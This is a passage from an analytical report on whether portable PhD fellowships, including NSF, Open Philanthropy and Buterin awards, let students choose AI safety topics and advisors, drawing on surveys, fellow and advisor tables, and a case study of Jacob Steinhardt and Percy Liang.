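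They also adjusted for differences that remained within that group. They used each person's background to estimate their chance of getting the award, then gave more weight to people whose actual result was less likely. The background data included age, sex, race, parents' education, field, and the types of university the applicant came from and planned to attend.

Respondents rated their agreement with the statement "I had opportunities to choose research projects" on a five-point scale, as a measure of their freedom to choose a topic. Fellows scored 0.102 standard deviations higher than people with honorable mentions. A standard deviation measures how widely the answers are spread, and a difference of this size means that the average fellow reported more choice than 54 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if the award had no effect. Researchers conventionally call an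 effect of 0.20 standard deviations small, so this one is very small.

If the standard deviation was one point on the five-point scale, the award could have an effect of 0.10 by moving one fellow in ten from "agree" to "strongly agree" and leaving the other nine unchanged.

The table gives this estimate and the others related to freedom and training. Bartolone and colleagues also ran two models with more controls. Both adjust for background a second time and let the award's effect differ by field and sex, among other things. One also lets the effect differ by university. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result, one that chance alone would be unlikely to produce.

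| Outcome | Main estimate | More controls | More controls, effect varies by university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities to choose projects | 0.102* | 0.144* | 0.145* |
| Ease of changing advisor | 0.021 | 0.111 | 0.131* |
| Ease of changing department | −0.054 | −0.047 | −0.040 |
| Changed field of study | −0.057 | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| Training or instruction received | −0.100* | −0.019 | −0.019 |
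| Opportunities for research through training | −0.102* | −0.020 | −0.013 |

The effect on choosing projects is the most reliable of these results because it appears in all three models and grows slightly with more controls.

The evidence on changing advisors is weaker. The main estimate is close to zero, and only one of the other two models gives a significant effect. Even if that model is right, the average fellow found it easier to change advisors than about 55 percent of the comparison group did. A large average effect is therefore unlikely, but Bartolone and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect differences of about 0.10, so they could easily have missed an effect half that size.

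The result on changing fields provides little evidence about students who want to move into AI safety. The survey divided science into about ten broad fields, one of which was computer science, so a student who switched from computer vision to safety would not have counted as changing fields.

### Did the freedom cost them training?

In the main estimates, fellows reported slightly less training than the comparison group. This fits the worry that fellows miss part of their apprenticeship, but the difference almost disappears in the models with more controls. Several of the survey's training questions were also about teaching methods, mentoring and the needs of industry or public policy, rather than research. Students who teach less would probably report less of this training even if their advisors taught them just as much about research.

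Fellows rated the guidance and support they received about the same as the comparison group did (a difference of 0.031), and their attitudes towards the faculty were also similar (0.018). Bartolone and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of the program (Goldsmith, Presley and Cooley, 2002) in which only 6 percent of fellows named isolation as a problem and 5 percent named fewer chances to work with professors. About two-fifths complained that the money ran out after three years.

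Fellows were noticeably less likely to have applied for their own research grants during graduate school, probably because they had less need to. This also means some students in the comparison group may have found other funding for their own topics, which would make the fellowship's effect on freedom look smaller.

### Why the survey could be wrong

NSF didn't choose fellows from the second group at random. Bartolone and colleagues acknowledge that characteristics they couldn't measure might have affected both who won the award and what happened afterwards. For example, NSF might have favored unusually independent applicants, who would have been more likely to work on their own topics even without the fellowship. In that case the true effect on choosing projects would be smaller than 0.10.

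There are also reasons to think the true effect is larger. People were describing their whole time in graduate school, not just the fellows' three paid years. Some universities, mostly private ones, also gave fellowships to some or all of their graduate students, and modeled some of these on NSF's, so a student there with an honorable mention from NSF could have had almost as much freedom as an NSF fellow.

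The question about projects is also vague. A student whose advisor offered a choice of three projects from the same grant could truthfully agree that there were opportunities to choose, and so could a student who arrived with a topic the advisor had never considered. Supporters of portable safety fellowships mostly care about the second kind of student, but the survey doesn't count them separately.

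### Did fellows go to different universities?

There is little sign that the award changed the kind of university students attended. In the second group, 94.1 percent of fellows went to universities with the highest level of research activity, the same share as in the comparison group. Private universities enrolled 46 percent of these fellows and 43.9 percent of the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups were also spread similarly across the country.

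Fellows from the top group went to private universities more often (49.6 percent) and were more likely to study in the Northeast. However, reviewers had rated these applicants highest, and they probably would have had better offers of admission even without the money.

These categories are too broad to settle the matter. Stanford and Caltech are both private research universities in the West, so the figures would not show whether a student used the award to choose one over the other. The figures are also plain percentages, without the adjustments that Bartolone and colleagues made when they estimated effects. They also asked people about transfers between universities, but seem not to have estimated whether the award made transfers more common.

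People's reasons for choosing a program were similar too. In the second group, 65.5 percent of fellows said they had wanted to work with a specific professor, compared with 64.0 percent of people with honorable mentions. The clearest difference was that 18.6 percent of these fellows chose a program partly for the chance to teach, compared with 26.2 percent of those with honorable mentions.

Among fellows in general, the wish to work with a specific professor influenced 59 percent of those who applied between 1994 and 1998 and 72 percent of those who applied between 2009 and 2011. For many recent fellows, choosing a university has therefore also meant choosing an advisor.

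### What professors noticed

Bartolone and colleagues also interviewed more than 150 professors, administrators and other staff at 24 universities, which together hosted 62 percent of fellows in 2012. Most thought fellows had much the same experience as other students in their department.

Some professors said that fellows were freer to choose a project because they weren't limited to projects a professor's grants could pay for. This freedom varied by subject. Fellows in laboratories that rely on expensive equipment generally had to choose projects close to the professor's existing work, because they had no other access to the equipment or space. Several interviewees pointed out that in any field where research is expensive, a fellowship with no research budget leaves a student dependent on a laboratory.

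Several professors also said that some of their colleagues would see a fellow as a "free" student and might make room for one in a full laboratory. Supporters of portable awards hope fellows will have this leverage. Others warned that a professor might be less willing to take a student who depended less on the professor's resources, though nobody said they felt this way themselves.

These interviews help explain why the average effect in the survey is so small, but they are weak evidence about how often a fellowship gives a student an option they would not otherwise have had. Each university's fellowship official suggested whom to interview, and the professors gave general impressions rather than describing students they had turned away.

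### What publication records add

Graddy-Reed and colleagues looked at what fellows went on to do, which avoids relying on people's memories. They followed 3,678 people, split almost evenly between fellows and honorable mentions from 1995 to 2005. Their data cover the five years before each person's result and the ten years after it.

Each fellow was matched with up to two people with honorable mentions who shared the fellow's gender, field and graduate university, had attended a similar type of undergraduate college, and had applied at about the same time. The groups were then matched again on other characteristics, including whether the student had already published and the advisor's gender.

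The award raised a student's chance of finishing the PhD by an estimated 2.5 percentage points. It also made fellows 4.3 points more likely to start their careers in an academic research job, but no more likely to start in a tenure-track post. Fellows published somewhat more, and their papers received more citations.

The award also made students 4.2 percentage points more likely to have published with their advisor. The share of a student's papers written with the advisor didn't change, so fellows seem to have published more both with their advisors and without them. The increase in the chance of a joint paper was larger, at 7.4 points, among 885 students whose advisors had supervised both fellows and people with honorable mentions.

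This is good evidence that the typical fellow keeps working with their advisor, but we can learn almost nothing from it about who chose the topic. A student would probably publish with their advisor whether they had persuaded the advisor to try something new or used the fellowship to spend more time on the advisor's own project. Telling these cases apart would require comparing the subject of the student's papers with what the advisor was already working on, which Graddy-Reed and colleagues did not do.

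Graddy-Reed and colleagues also can't show whether the money changed where students enrolled, because they compared fellows with honorable mentions at the same university. Suppose the award let a student turn down a state university for MIT. That student would be compared with an honorable mention who was also at MIT, so any benefit of getting to MIT would drop out of the comparison. The honorable mention might also have been a slightly stronger applicant, having got into MIT without the award, which would make the fellowship look less useful than it was.

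Graddy-Reed and colleagues ran a small survey alongside the main study that gives more direct evidence on freedom. One fellow called the award "key in allowing me to choose my own research directions". Another said it had allowed riskier research, which paid off. Of the 114 students who answered the open question about their experience, 63 percent were positive and 7 percent negative. The answers show that some fellows felt freer because of the award, but not how many, because most of the roughly 1,300 students the researchers emailed didn't answer the question.

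Graddy-Reed and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the fellowship's money from the effect of its prestige, so a less famous fellowship that paid the same amount might give students less freedom to choose their research.

### A less favorable result from biomedicine

Not every study finds fellowships better than assistantships. *Training the scientific workforce* (Blume-Kohout and Adhikari, 2016) examined biomedical PhD programs after a taskforce at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had recommended supporting fewer students through research assistantships and more through fellowships and traineeships. A traineeship is similar to a fellowship, but a university department wins the money and chooses the students who receive it.

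Blume-Kohout and Adhikari used a statistical method that tries to separate the effect of funding from other differences between departments. They found that more NIH fellowships and traineeships led departments to enroll more students, especially women. But according to a summary in *Illuminating systematic differences in no job offers for STEM doctoral recipients* (2020), students who had mainly been research assistants were 4.6 to 11 percentage points more likely than those on fellowships to take a job in research and development. That article suggests this is because an assistant's work contributes directly to the professor's output, so the professor has more to gain from training and managing an assistant than from doing the same for a student with outside money.

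If that explanation is right, students with outside money may gain freedom but lose some of their advisor's attention. The job figures don't prove this, though, because students with more freedom may be more likely to discover they would rather do something other than research. They would count as a loss in this comparison even if their training had been excellent.

Graddy-Reed and colleagues, who found that fellows were more likely to go into academic research, attribute the disagreement to differences between the studies. Their NSF study covers many sciences and a fellowship that students win at the start of graduate school. The NIH study covers one area of science, and some of its students had traineeships that they couldn't have taken to another university. For a student deciding whether to accept a portable award, the NSF results are probably the better guide.

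No study published since 2022 appears to have measured whether portable funding changes a student's topic or advisor. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* (2023) examines whether people who receive NIH training fellowships later seek and win NIH research funding. In *Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem*, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues assembled data on nearly everyone who has earned an American PhD in science or engineering since 1950. They study who paid for the training and how public money affected the scientific workforce, and they find that the federal government is by far the largest funder. Researchers might eventually be able to use data on this scale to compare fellows' thesis topics with their advisors' earlier work.

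### How far this carries over to AI safety

The best estimate is that an NSF fellowship increases students' sense of choice over their projects by 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations on average. This small average could reflect a large effect on a few students. If nine in ten fellows were happy with a topic that their advisor's grant already covered, the fellowship couldn't have given them much more choice. An effect of one standard deviation on the remaining tenth, which is above the conventional 0.80 threshold for a large effect, would produce an average of 0.10.

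Students who apply for a safety fellowship are more likely to belong to that remaining tenth, since they have a particular topic in mind and many advisors have no grant for it. The effect on them is therefore probably bigger than on the average NSF fellow, but this is only a guess because neither study identifies students who wanted a topic their advisors couldn't fund.

Only about 6 percent of the fellows in the NORC survey studied computer science. In that field, the models with more controls imply an effect of about 0.11 on choosing projects and between 0.01 and 0.03 on changing advisors. Neither effect differs from the average for all fields by more than chance could explain.

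Computer science students may also have had better fellowships available to them than NSF's. Among computer science fellows from the 2009 to 2011 rounds, 52 percent said some other fellowship was more desirable, compared with 5 percent of fellows in the social sciences. If students who missed the NSF award often won one of these instead, the survey would understate the effect of a fellowship on a student with no other outside funding.

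The professors' remarks about equipment probably apply to parts of AI. Students who want to run experiments on very large models need a lot of computing power, so they may have to choose research close to what the advisor's group is already paying for. Those who work on theory or small models need less from the group. The research funds that came with some safety fellowships would have eased this constraint a little.

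Some safety fellowships funded students for longer than NSF's three years, which should also have left them freer to choose their research. But these awards carried less prestige outside the field, and Buterin fellows had to keep their research within existential safety.

Comparing safety fellows with the applicants who came closest to winning would be the obvious way to settle the question. The funders should know who those applicants were, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. A small effect would also be hard to detect, because the Open Philanthropy and Buterin programs had only 53 different fellows between them. With 53 people in each group, a survey like NORC's could reliably detect only an effect of more than half a standard deviation. Detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations would require roughly 1,600 people in each group.

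## Which universities and advisors did safety fellows choose?

Neither NSF study followed students who set out to work on AI safety, but safety funders publish their fellows' names, so we can see where those fellows went. Of the 15 Buterin fellows in the classes of 2022 to 2025, about nine had an advisor who was already established in safety research, and six were at UC Berkeley. Most Open Philanthropy fellows worked with mainstream advisors. But most Open Philanthropy fellows and at least six Buterin fellows had already started their PhDs when they won, so the award can't have helped them choose where to enroll.

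### A rule for sorting advisors

In the table below, an advisor is safety-established if, before the fellow joined, the advisor had published on preventing serious harm from advanced AI, led a group devoted to that subject or publicly committed to it. Research that makes robots or image classifiers more reliable doesn't count unless the advisor had connected it to the risks of advanced AI. All other advisors are mainstream. A fellow with several advisors is counted as having a safety-established advisor if at least one of them qualifies.

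Some professors clearly meet this test. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley safety group, in 2016. Jacob Steinhardt, also at Berkeley, says in the Future of Life Institute's *Jacob Noah Steinhardt* that he has written several position papers on safety research agendas. The forum writer anon a had already named him in 2019 as a supervisor interested in safety. David Krueger of Cambridge co-wrote a long research agenda on existential safety in 2020. Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked on alignment at Berkeley before moving to MIT, where he leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group.

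The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community* is a useful check on these labels. It listed 34 faculty members in April 2024 and 64 by October 2026. But it can't show who was established, because professors have to apply to join. Some may have joined to get a fellow, since the page invites applications from professors who want "free funding for grad students", and others with a long record in safety may never have applied. The 2024 list also came too late to show what a professor had done before the first fellows started in 2022.

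### The Buterin fellows

A question mark in the table means that the entry is doubtful.

| Fellow | Class | University | Advisor | Type of advisor | When the award came |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usman Anwar | 2022 | Cambridge | David Krueger | Established | During the PhD |
| Stephen Casper | 2022 | MIT | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Established | Unclear |
| Xin Cynthia Chen | 2022 | ETH Zurich | Andreas Krause | Mainstream? | Before the PhD |
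| Erik Jenner | 2022 | UC Berkeley | Stuart Russell | Established | Before the PhD |
| Zhijing Jin | 2022 | Max Planck Institute and ETH Zurich | Bernhard Schölkopf and three others | Mainstream | During the PhD |
| Erik Jones | 2022 | UC Berkeley | Jacob Steinhardt | Established | During the PhD |
| Alexander Pan | 2022 | UC Berkeley | Jacob Steinhardt | Established | Before the PhD |
| Johannes Treutlein | 2022 | UC Berkeley | Stuart Russell | Established | Before the PhD |
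| Yawen Duan | 2023? | Cambridge, later Oxford | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 2023 | Carnegie Mellon | Vincent Conitzer? | Established? | Unclear |
| Kayo Yin | 2023 | UC Berkeley | Jacob Steinhardt and Dan Klein | Established | During the PhD |
| Luke Bailey | 2024 | Stanford | Tengyu Ma and Tatsunori Hashimoto | Mainstream | Before the PhD? |
| Angira Sharma | 2024 | Oxford | Anisoara Calinescu and Philip Torr | Mainstream? | During the PhD |
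| Samyak Jain | 2025 | UC Berkeley | Dawn Song and Stuart Russell | Established | Before the PhD? |
| Jared Moore | 2025 | Stanford | Nick Haber | Mainstream | During the PhD |

Most of the advisors' names come from the institute's short biographies of its fellows. The websites of Pan, Yin and Bailey and the University of Oxford's *Angira Sharma* give the same names as the biographies. The source for Casper is SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025), a contributor's biography on a Singapore government website.

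By this count, nine fellows had an advisor established in AI safety, five had a mainstream advisor, and Duan's advisor is unknown. Reclassifying the four doubtful cases could put the number with an established safety advisor anywhere from eight to twelve.

Krause's classification is uncertain because of an earlier student, Felix Berkenkamp, who was in Open Philanthropy's first class of fellows in 2018 and worked with Krause on robots that learn without breaking safety limits. If this work counts as AI safety research, Krause was already established. However, the Future of Life Institute's definition of existential safety doesn't automatically include preventing accidents, and Krause is on neither version of its faculty list.

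Torr was not on the 2024 list but had joined by October 2026. Barez was already leading safety research in Torr's group around the end of 2023, but Sharma had probably started there before then, so the table still classes Torr as mainstream.

Oesterheld's advisor is probably Conitzer, who works on cooperative AI and was on the 2024 list.

The mainstream labels are generally less certain than the established ones, because it is harder to show that a professor had no record in safety than to show that they had one, which can take only a single paper. For Schölkopf, Ma, Hashimoto and Haber, the label depends a good deal on their absence from the faculty list.

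According to the Future of Life Institute's *Zhijing Jin*, Jin was a PhD student at the Max Planck Institute in Germany and at ETH Zurich in Switzerland. Jones (2022), in *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*, also placed Jin at the Max Planck Institute when announcing the first class. The Future of Life Institute now lists Jin at the University of Toronto, where Jin later became an assistant professor.

In August 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed Duan at Cambridge in the class of 2023, but by October it listed Duan at Oxford in the class of 2026. The institute's biography, *Yawen Duan*, mentions a master's degree from Cambridge but no PhD there. Duan may have postponed the fellowship and then taken it to another university, which would be a good example of portability. Duan may instead have won a second award.

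Russell and Steinhardt each advise three of the six fellows at Berkeley, so together they supervise two-fifths of the fellows in the table. Two of the six, Jain and Yin, also have a second advisor. No other professor is known to advise more than one fellow.

The institute has since added Joie Zhang at the University of Washington and Lisa Thiergart at Oxford to the class of 2026. After these additions and Duan's move, the current list has three fellows at Oxford and one at Cambridge.

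### Who had the award in time to choose?

Six of the 15 fellows were already PhD students. Sharma is the clearest example, since Oxford gives Sharma's leaving date as October 2024, the same year as the award. Stanford HAI's *The Realities and Illusions of AI*, a page for a talk in May 2024, lists Moore as a PhD candidate a year before Moore's fellowship class. The fellowship could still have changed these students' topics, given them more time for research, or helped them switch advisors, although there is no sign that any of them switched advisors.

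Another six won their fellowships before starting a PhD, or probably did. The funders' biographies describe Chen, Jenner, Treutlein and Pan as incoming students. According to Bailey's website, Bailey already had the award as a first-year student. Jain's website dates from a research job in India before the PhD. The timing for the remaining three is unclear.

Even the incoming students may have chosen a university before they learned they had won a fellowship. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Zhijing Jin, Future of Life Institute, Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship* (2022) is dated May 4, almost three weeks after April 15, the usual deadline for accepting a funded offer from an American PhD program. The funder may have told the winners privately some weeks earlier. If it didn't, the American fellows in the first class would have had to choose without knowing they had the funding.

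Four of the six incoming fellows joined an established advisor, all at Berkeley. At least one of them already had ties there, since Jenner had worked on reward learning (inferring what people want from their behavior or feedback) with CHAI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Erik Jenner*.

Students also didn't need one of these fellowships to get into CHAI. In August 2022, CHAI (2022) announced four new PhD students: Jenner, Treutlein, Jakub Grudzien and Shreyas Kapur. Grudzien and Kapur are on neither funder's list of fellows, so CHAI evidently had some other way to take students that year. Those two may have had other outside money, and Jenner and Treutlein might have been turned away without their fellowships.

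Chen and Bailey come closest to what supporters of portable fellowships hoped for. Both had done research at CHAI, then joined advisors classed as mainstream in the table. But neither is a clear example of leverage, because Krause's group was already working on safe learning, and Bailey also has a Stanford Graduate Fellowship, which might have given Bailey the same choice of advisors.

Jin already had mainstream advisors when the award came. Existing students were eligible only if they had no other funding for safety work, so the fellowship may have paid for research that Jin's advisors couldn't support. Jin was using causal inference, a method for separating causes from correlations, to make language models more robust and easier to explain. The biography describes this as part of "inner alignment", the problem of getting a model to pursue the goal its designers trained it for. But it was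 also a natural topic for the group, because Schölkopf is a leading researcher on causality.

### The Open Philanthropy fellows

Open Philanthropy's fellows went to much the same universities. The next table lists Jin under ETH Zurich, and the five students who held both awards appear in both columns.

| University | Buterin fellows, 2022–2025 | Open Philanthropy fellows, 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|
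| UC Berkeley | 6 | 12 |
| Stanford | 2 | 11 |
| Oxford | 1 | 4 |
| MIT | 1 | 4 |
| ETH Zurich | 2 | 3 |
| Cambridge | 2 | 2 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 1 | 2 |
| Others | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **15** | **41** |

The total of 41 includes five fellows from 2021. Open Philanthropy announced four fellows that year at a cost of $1 million, but its announcement describes five people. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, lists five fellows and $1.3 million. If the $1.3 million figure is right, the whole program cost about $9 million rather than $8.7 million.

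Berkeley and Stanford together had just over half the fellows in each program, but the types of advisor differed. Of the 35 Open Philanthropy fellows whose advisors are known, only ten had a safety-established advisor by the same coding rule. The number would rise to 14 if Krause were counted as safety-established, along with Percy Liang of Stanford, who worked on making machine learning reliable.

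Established advisors became much more common in the last class. From 2018 to 2021, only four of the 24 fellows with known advisors had an established one: Smitha Milli, who worked with Anca Dragan of CHAI, and three students of Steinhardt's. In 2022, six out of 11 did. Russell advised four of these six, including Adam Gleave, according to Gleave's Foresight Institute profile, and Krueger advised the other two.

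This change is probably partly due to which advisors were available. Steinhardt and Krueger became professors only around 2019 and 2021, so the earliest fellows could hardly have chosen them. The Future of Life Institute also paid half the cost of three of the six, whose research had to meet its narrower definition of safety.

The earlier pattern fits Catherine's remark in the 2019 forum discussion that most of the fellows weren't early-career safety researchers. She was almost certainly Catherine Olsson, whom Open Philanthropy names as one of two investigators for the 2020 class. Only the first two classes existed when she wrote, and of their 11 fellows with known advisors, only Milli had an established advisor. According to Open Philanthropy, another of the 11, Aidan Gomez, was looking for ways to scale neural networks "towards trillions of parameters", which is closer to making AI more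 capable than to making it safe.

However, an advisor's record is only a rough guide to a student's research. Ethan Perez, a 2020 fellow, had mainstream advisors at New York University but was studying how to train AI systems to answer questions that people can't. That is close to a central problem in safety research: how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisors. He was later on the Future of Life Institute's list of researchers who want AI to be safe.

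The Open Philanthropy fellowship could have influenced only a few fellows' choice of university, because the announcements describe six of the 41 fellows as incoming students. Three of those six also held Buterin awards. Across both programs, nine of the 51 people in these classes are known or likely to have won a fellowship before starting a PhD.

### Other explanations for the pattern

The Buterin table gives little support to the idea that portable fellowships work, because supporters could count opposite results as a success. More than half the fellows got an advisor who knew the field, which supporters could cite in the fellowships' favor. But if every fellow had gone to a mainstream advisor, supporters could have cited that too, because the money was also supposed to bring safety research into new groups. To test the idea, we would need to know what offers each student would have had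 without the award.

The Buterin fellowship requires an advisor to confirm support for the student's safety research, so a student whose advisor refused would not appear in the table. The table therefore can't show how often advisors refused students who offered to bring their own funding.

The institute also steers applicants towards professors it knows. It again held an information session for shortlisted applicants in the second round, which the fellows Chen and Jin advertised in a 2022 post. Since at least April 2024, it has told fellowship applicants on its faculty page to use the list there to find a mentor. An applicant who followed this advice would probably end up with an established advisor, whether or not the money gave them leverage.

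Reviewers may have added to the effect. A panel of 25 academics chose the first eight PhD fellows and one postdoctoral fellow from almost 100 applications. Reviewers who want to fund good safety research have a reason to prefer applicants heading for a well-known safety group, where their projects are more likely to succeed. If the panel did favor such applicants, the choice of advisor would have helped students get the fellowship, rather than the fellowship influencing their choice of advisor.

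Many of the fellows might have joined the same groups without the money. Casper, Chen, Jenner and Bailey had all worked with CHAI before their PhDs, and Jain had been an intern in Krueger's lab. The newest fellows also had safety experience. Zhang had been a scholar at MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with safety researchers. Thiergart had led a technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety nonprofit, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart*. People with this experience know the professors in the field and can get recommendations from them, which may matter more for admission than a fellowship does.

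Open Philanthropy's fellowship was also very competitive. Its first four classes drew more than 1,100 applications for 30 places, a success rate of under 3 percent. Students who can win such a fellowship usually have good, funded offers from several universities.

There are also too few fellows to infer much about future ones. Four of the six incoming Buterin fellows had an established advisor. If those six were a random sample of all the students who might win such an award, the share of those students with an established advisor could be anywhere from about 22 to 96 percent.

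Neither funder appears to have published a survey of its fellows or a comparison with rejected applicants. The Future of Life Institute credits its fellows with "a deep and lasting impact" and lists some of their papers, but it doesn't report which universities or advisors had rejected fellows before they received funding, or whether any reversed that decision afterward.

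## Did funded students move mainstream advisors towards safety?

The 2019 forum post that proposed AI safety scholarships also responded to people who would rather fund professors and let them choose the students. Its writer thought that having interested PhD students was one of the best ways to get a professor interested in a new topic. If so, a fellowship could have effects long after it ended, because an advisor who took up safety research would train other students in it. The post gave no examples, and the commenters debated other points.

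The most likely example predates all of the safety fellowships. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, took up safety research while supervising Jacob Steinhardt, a student with outside funding who was already worried about the risks of AI. Steinhardt probably influenced the change, but the available evidence doesn't prove it. Nobody appears to have published evidence that a Buterin or Open Philanthropy fellow changed an advisor's research.

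### What would count as evidence

A joint safety paper is the weakest evidence that a funded student moved an advisor towards safety. Advisors put their names on much of what their students write, and an advisor can help with a paper's mathematics without caring why the student chose the topic. Joint papers are also the easiest evidence to collect, and the Future of Life Institute doesn't report what its fellows' advisors worked on afterwards.

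Safety work that an advisor does after the funded student has left is stronger evidence that the advisor moved towards safety, especially if it involves new co-authors. By then the advisor is no longer just going along with the student's wishes.

Applying for safety grants or recruiting more students to work on safety is even stronger evidence that an advisor has moved towards safety, since both take effort and commit the group for years. But a grant may not show whose idea the research was. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University AI Alignment Research Barrett and Viteri* describes a grant of $153,820 for work by Clark Barrett, a professor, and Scott Viteri, a student. Viteri might have persuaded Barrett to take up the subject, or Barrett might have been looking for a student to work on it.

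The most direct evidence is an advisor's account of what the student changed. Advisors can misremember or be generous to former students, so their accounts are most useful when they match papers and grants from the time.

All of this evidence depends on knowing what the advisor was working on before the student arrived. A professor who publishes on safety with a fellow in 2024 may have started working on it in 2019, before the fellow arrived.

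### Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang

Steinhardt won a Hertz fellowship in 2012, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*. The fellowship is a general award for PhD students in applied science and engineering. It gave Steinhardt outside funding with no conditions about safety, although it may have limited the choice of university.

Jacob Steinhardt was interested in safety before starting a PhD. In Imbue's podcast interview *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*, Steinhardt recalls thinking in 2011 that AI would have a huge impact within 50 or 100 years. Steinhardt had read arguments that it could be very dangerous and others that it could be one of the best technologies ever, and chose to study machine learning partly to find out which were right.

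Liang then specialized in language. In Potts (2022), *Podcast episode*, a Stanford colleague describes Liang's thesis work on semantic parsing, which turns ordinary sentences into logical statements that a computer can process. Steinhardt and Liang's first papers together had little to do with safety either. *Jacob Steinhardt (jsteinhardt@cs)* lists two from 2014 and several from 2015, mostly on how a program can make good predictions with limited computation.

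The table compares the two careers from that point on. The details of the grants to Liang come from Kumar's *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (2016), Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* and Good Ventures' *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*.

| Year | Steinhardt | Liang |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Publishes an essay on AI safety in June | Probably starts work on a $255,160 safety grant from the Future of Life Institute |
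| 2016 | Co-writes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, without Liang | Publishes a paper with Steinhardt under the safety grant |
| 2017 | Works with Liang on defenses against corrupted training data | Receives $1,337,600 from Open Philanthropy for four years of safety research |
| 2018 | Finishes the PhD, with Liang as supervisor | Continues under the Open Philanthropy grant |
| 2021 | Is a professor at Berkeley | Receives another $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy for three years |

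The year of Liang's first safety grant is inferred. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the institute funded 37 teams in its first round and expected most projects to start by September 2015.

The subject of that grant is the best reason to suspect that Steinhardt influenced Liang. Steinhardt told Imbue that worry about AI risk first led to an attempt to formally specify what a program should do. When this proved too hard, Steinhardt started asking when people could rely on a machine learning system. One weakness was that such systems are not guaranteed to work on data unlike their training data. Liang started from the same weakness in the proposal to the institute, writing that current algorithms assume training and test conditions are similar, and often fail silently when they are not. Steinhardt and Liang wrote one of the papers that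 came out of the grant, on estimating how often a model is wrong when training and test conditions differ.

So the student and the advisor were working on nearly the same problem at about the same time, and the student had cared about the motivation for it since before they met. But Liang could also have reached the problem independently. Another paper from the grant, a natural extension of Liang's earlier research, described a language system that, under certain assumptions, either answers correctly or declines to answer. In the interview with Potts, Liang says that semantic parsing is more "formal and principled" than today's large models and regrets that those models can't be correct by construction. Given these views, Liang may not have needed a student to argue that reliability matters.

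The 2017 grant is stronger evidence that Liang's research had changed. It paid for about three graduate students, and Liang planned to spend about 20 percent of his research time on the work. Possible topics included attacks that fool machine learning systems, methods for estimating a model's uncertainty, and ways to give an AI goals in ordinary language. Open Philanthropy had first paid $25,000 to give Liang time to plan the research. It disagreed with him about which problems mattered most, but was highly confident that he shared its interests and values.

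A fifth of his research time was a substantial commitment for Liang, though it left most of his time for other subjects. Steinhardt could have put Liang in touch with Open Philanthropy, since he consulted for it part-time while still a student, but its description of the grant doesn't mention him. Steinhardt was also recruiting other people to AI safety. *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt* (Kumar, 2016) records an $88,050 grant from the Future of Life Institute for a summer program meant to help make the next generation of AI researchers safety-conscious.

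Liang kept working on safety after Steinhardt left. Besides the $1.5 million in 2021, Open Philanthropy gave $2,937,000 for a Liang-led test of how capable AI agents are at cybersecurity tasks, according to its *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*. Liang and Steinhardt were still collaborating in 2025, when they wrote a paper with five others on AI "investigators" that draw particular behaviors out of language models (listed in ML Anthology's *Steinhardt, Jacob*).

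The case includes no statement by Liang that Steinhardt changed his mind. Liang has explained a later shift in his research towards foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI systems. In the interview with Potts, he credits GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and says he was a skeptic who "kind of got dragged into this". That doesn't count against Steinhardt's influence, because Liang's first safety grants came years earlier, but it does show that a new technology could redirect Liang's research without a student's help.

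Advisors also influenced their students. Steinhardt described to Imbue a graduate school advisor, evidently Liang, who examined ideas critically and insisted on a clear motivation for every project. Steinhardt's thesis, *Robust learning* (2018), is about learning from data that contain errors or deliberate corruption. By then it would have been hard for anyone, including Steinhardt and Liang, to say which of them the topic belonged to.

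It is even less certain that the fellowship contributed to any influence Steinhardt had on Liang. Outside money may have made it easier for Steinhardt to spend years moving between topics, the first of which he later judged a poor choice, but Liang might have allowed the same for a student paid from a grant. The case is also weak evidence about advisors with no interest in safety, since Liang seems to have been receptive from early on.

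### Other students and advisors

A student worried about AI risk can also spend years in a group without any obvious effect on its views. David Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, went there to study under Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning. Krueger told Canada's parliament that he already feared superintelligent AI could cause human extinction and hoped the experts would have good reasons not to be concerned, but he found that nobody was really thinking about it. He said the subject was taboo for most of his time in the field, and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

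Bengio eventually became one of the best-known scientists to warn about these risks. Krueger may have had some influence on that, but the notes to *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice* attribute Bengio's growing concern to reading more about the topic. Because the student was worried before the advisor, it would be easy to give the student too much credit. It is also unclear how Krueger paid for the degree, so the case provides little evidence about portable funding.

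It would also be easy to wrongly credit Luke Bailey, the Buterin fellow at Stanford, with moving an advisor towards safety. Bailey wants to make AI models safer and more robust. One of Bailey's two advisors, Tatsunori Hashimoto, had no known record in safety when Bailey joined, but then co-authored the 2025 paper on AI investigators. Bailey was not an author of that paper, while Liang and Steinhardt were. If Hashimoto does more safety research in future, their influence will be at least as good an explanation as Bailey's.

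Two more student-advisor pairs would be worth checking year by year. Ethan Perez, the Open Philanthropy fellow at New York University, worked with Kyunghyun Cho, and Caspar Oesterheld, a Buterin fellow at Carnegie Mellon, probably works with Vincent Conitzer. Neither pair is evidence for or against the claim until somebody compares what the professors did before and after the students arrived. Conitzer's case would be harder to interpret because his own work on cooperative AI is so close to Oesterheld's.

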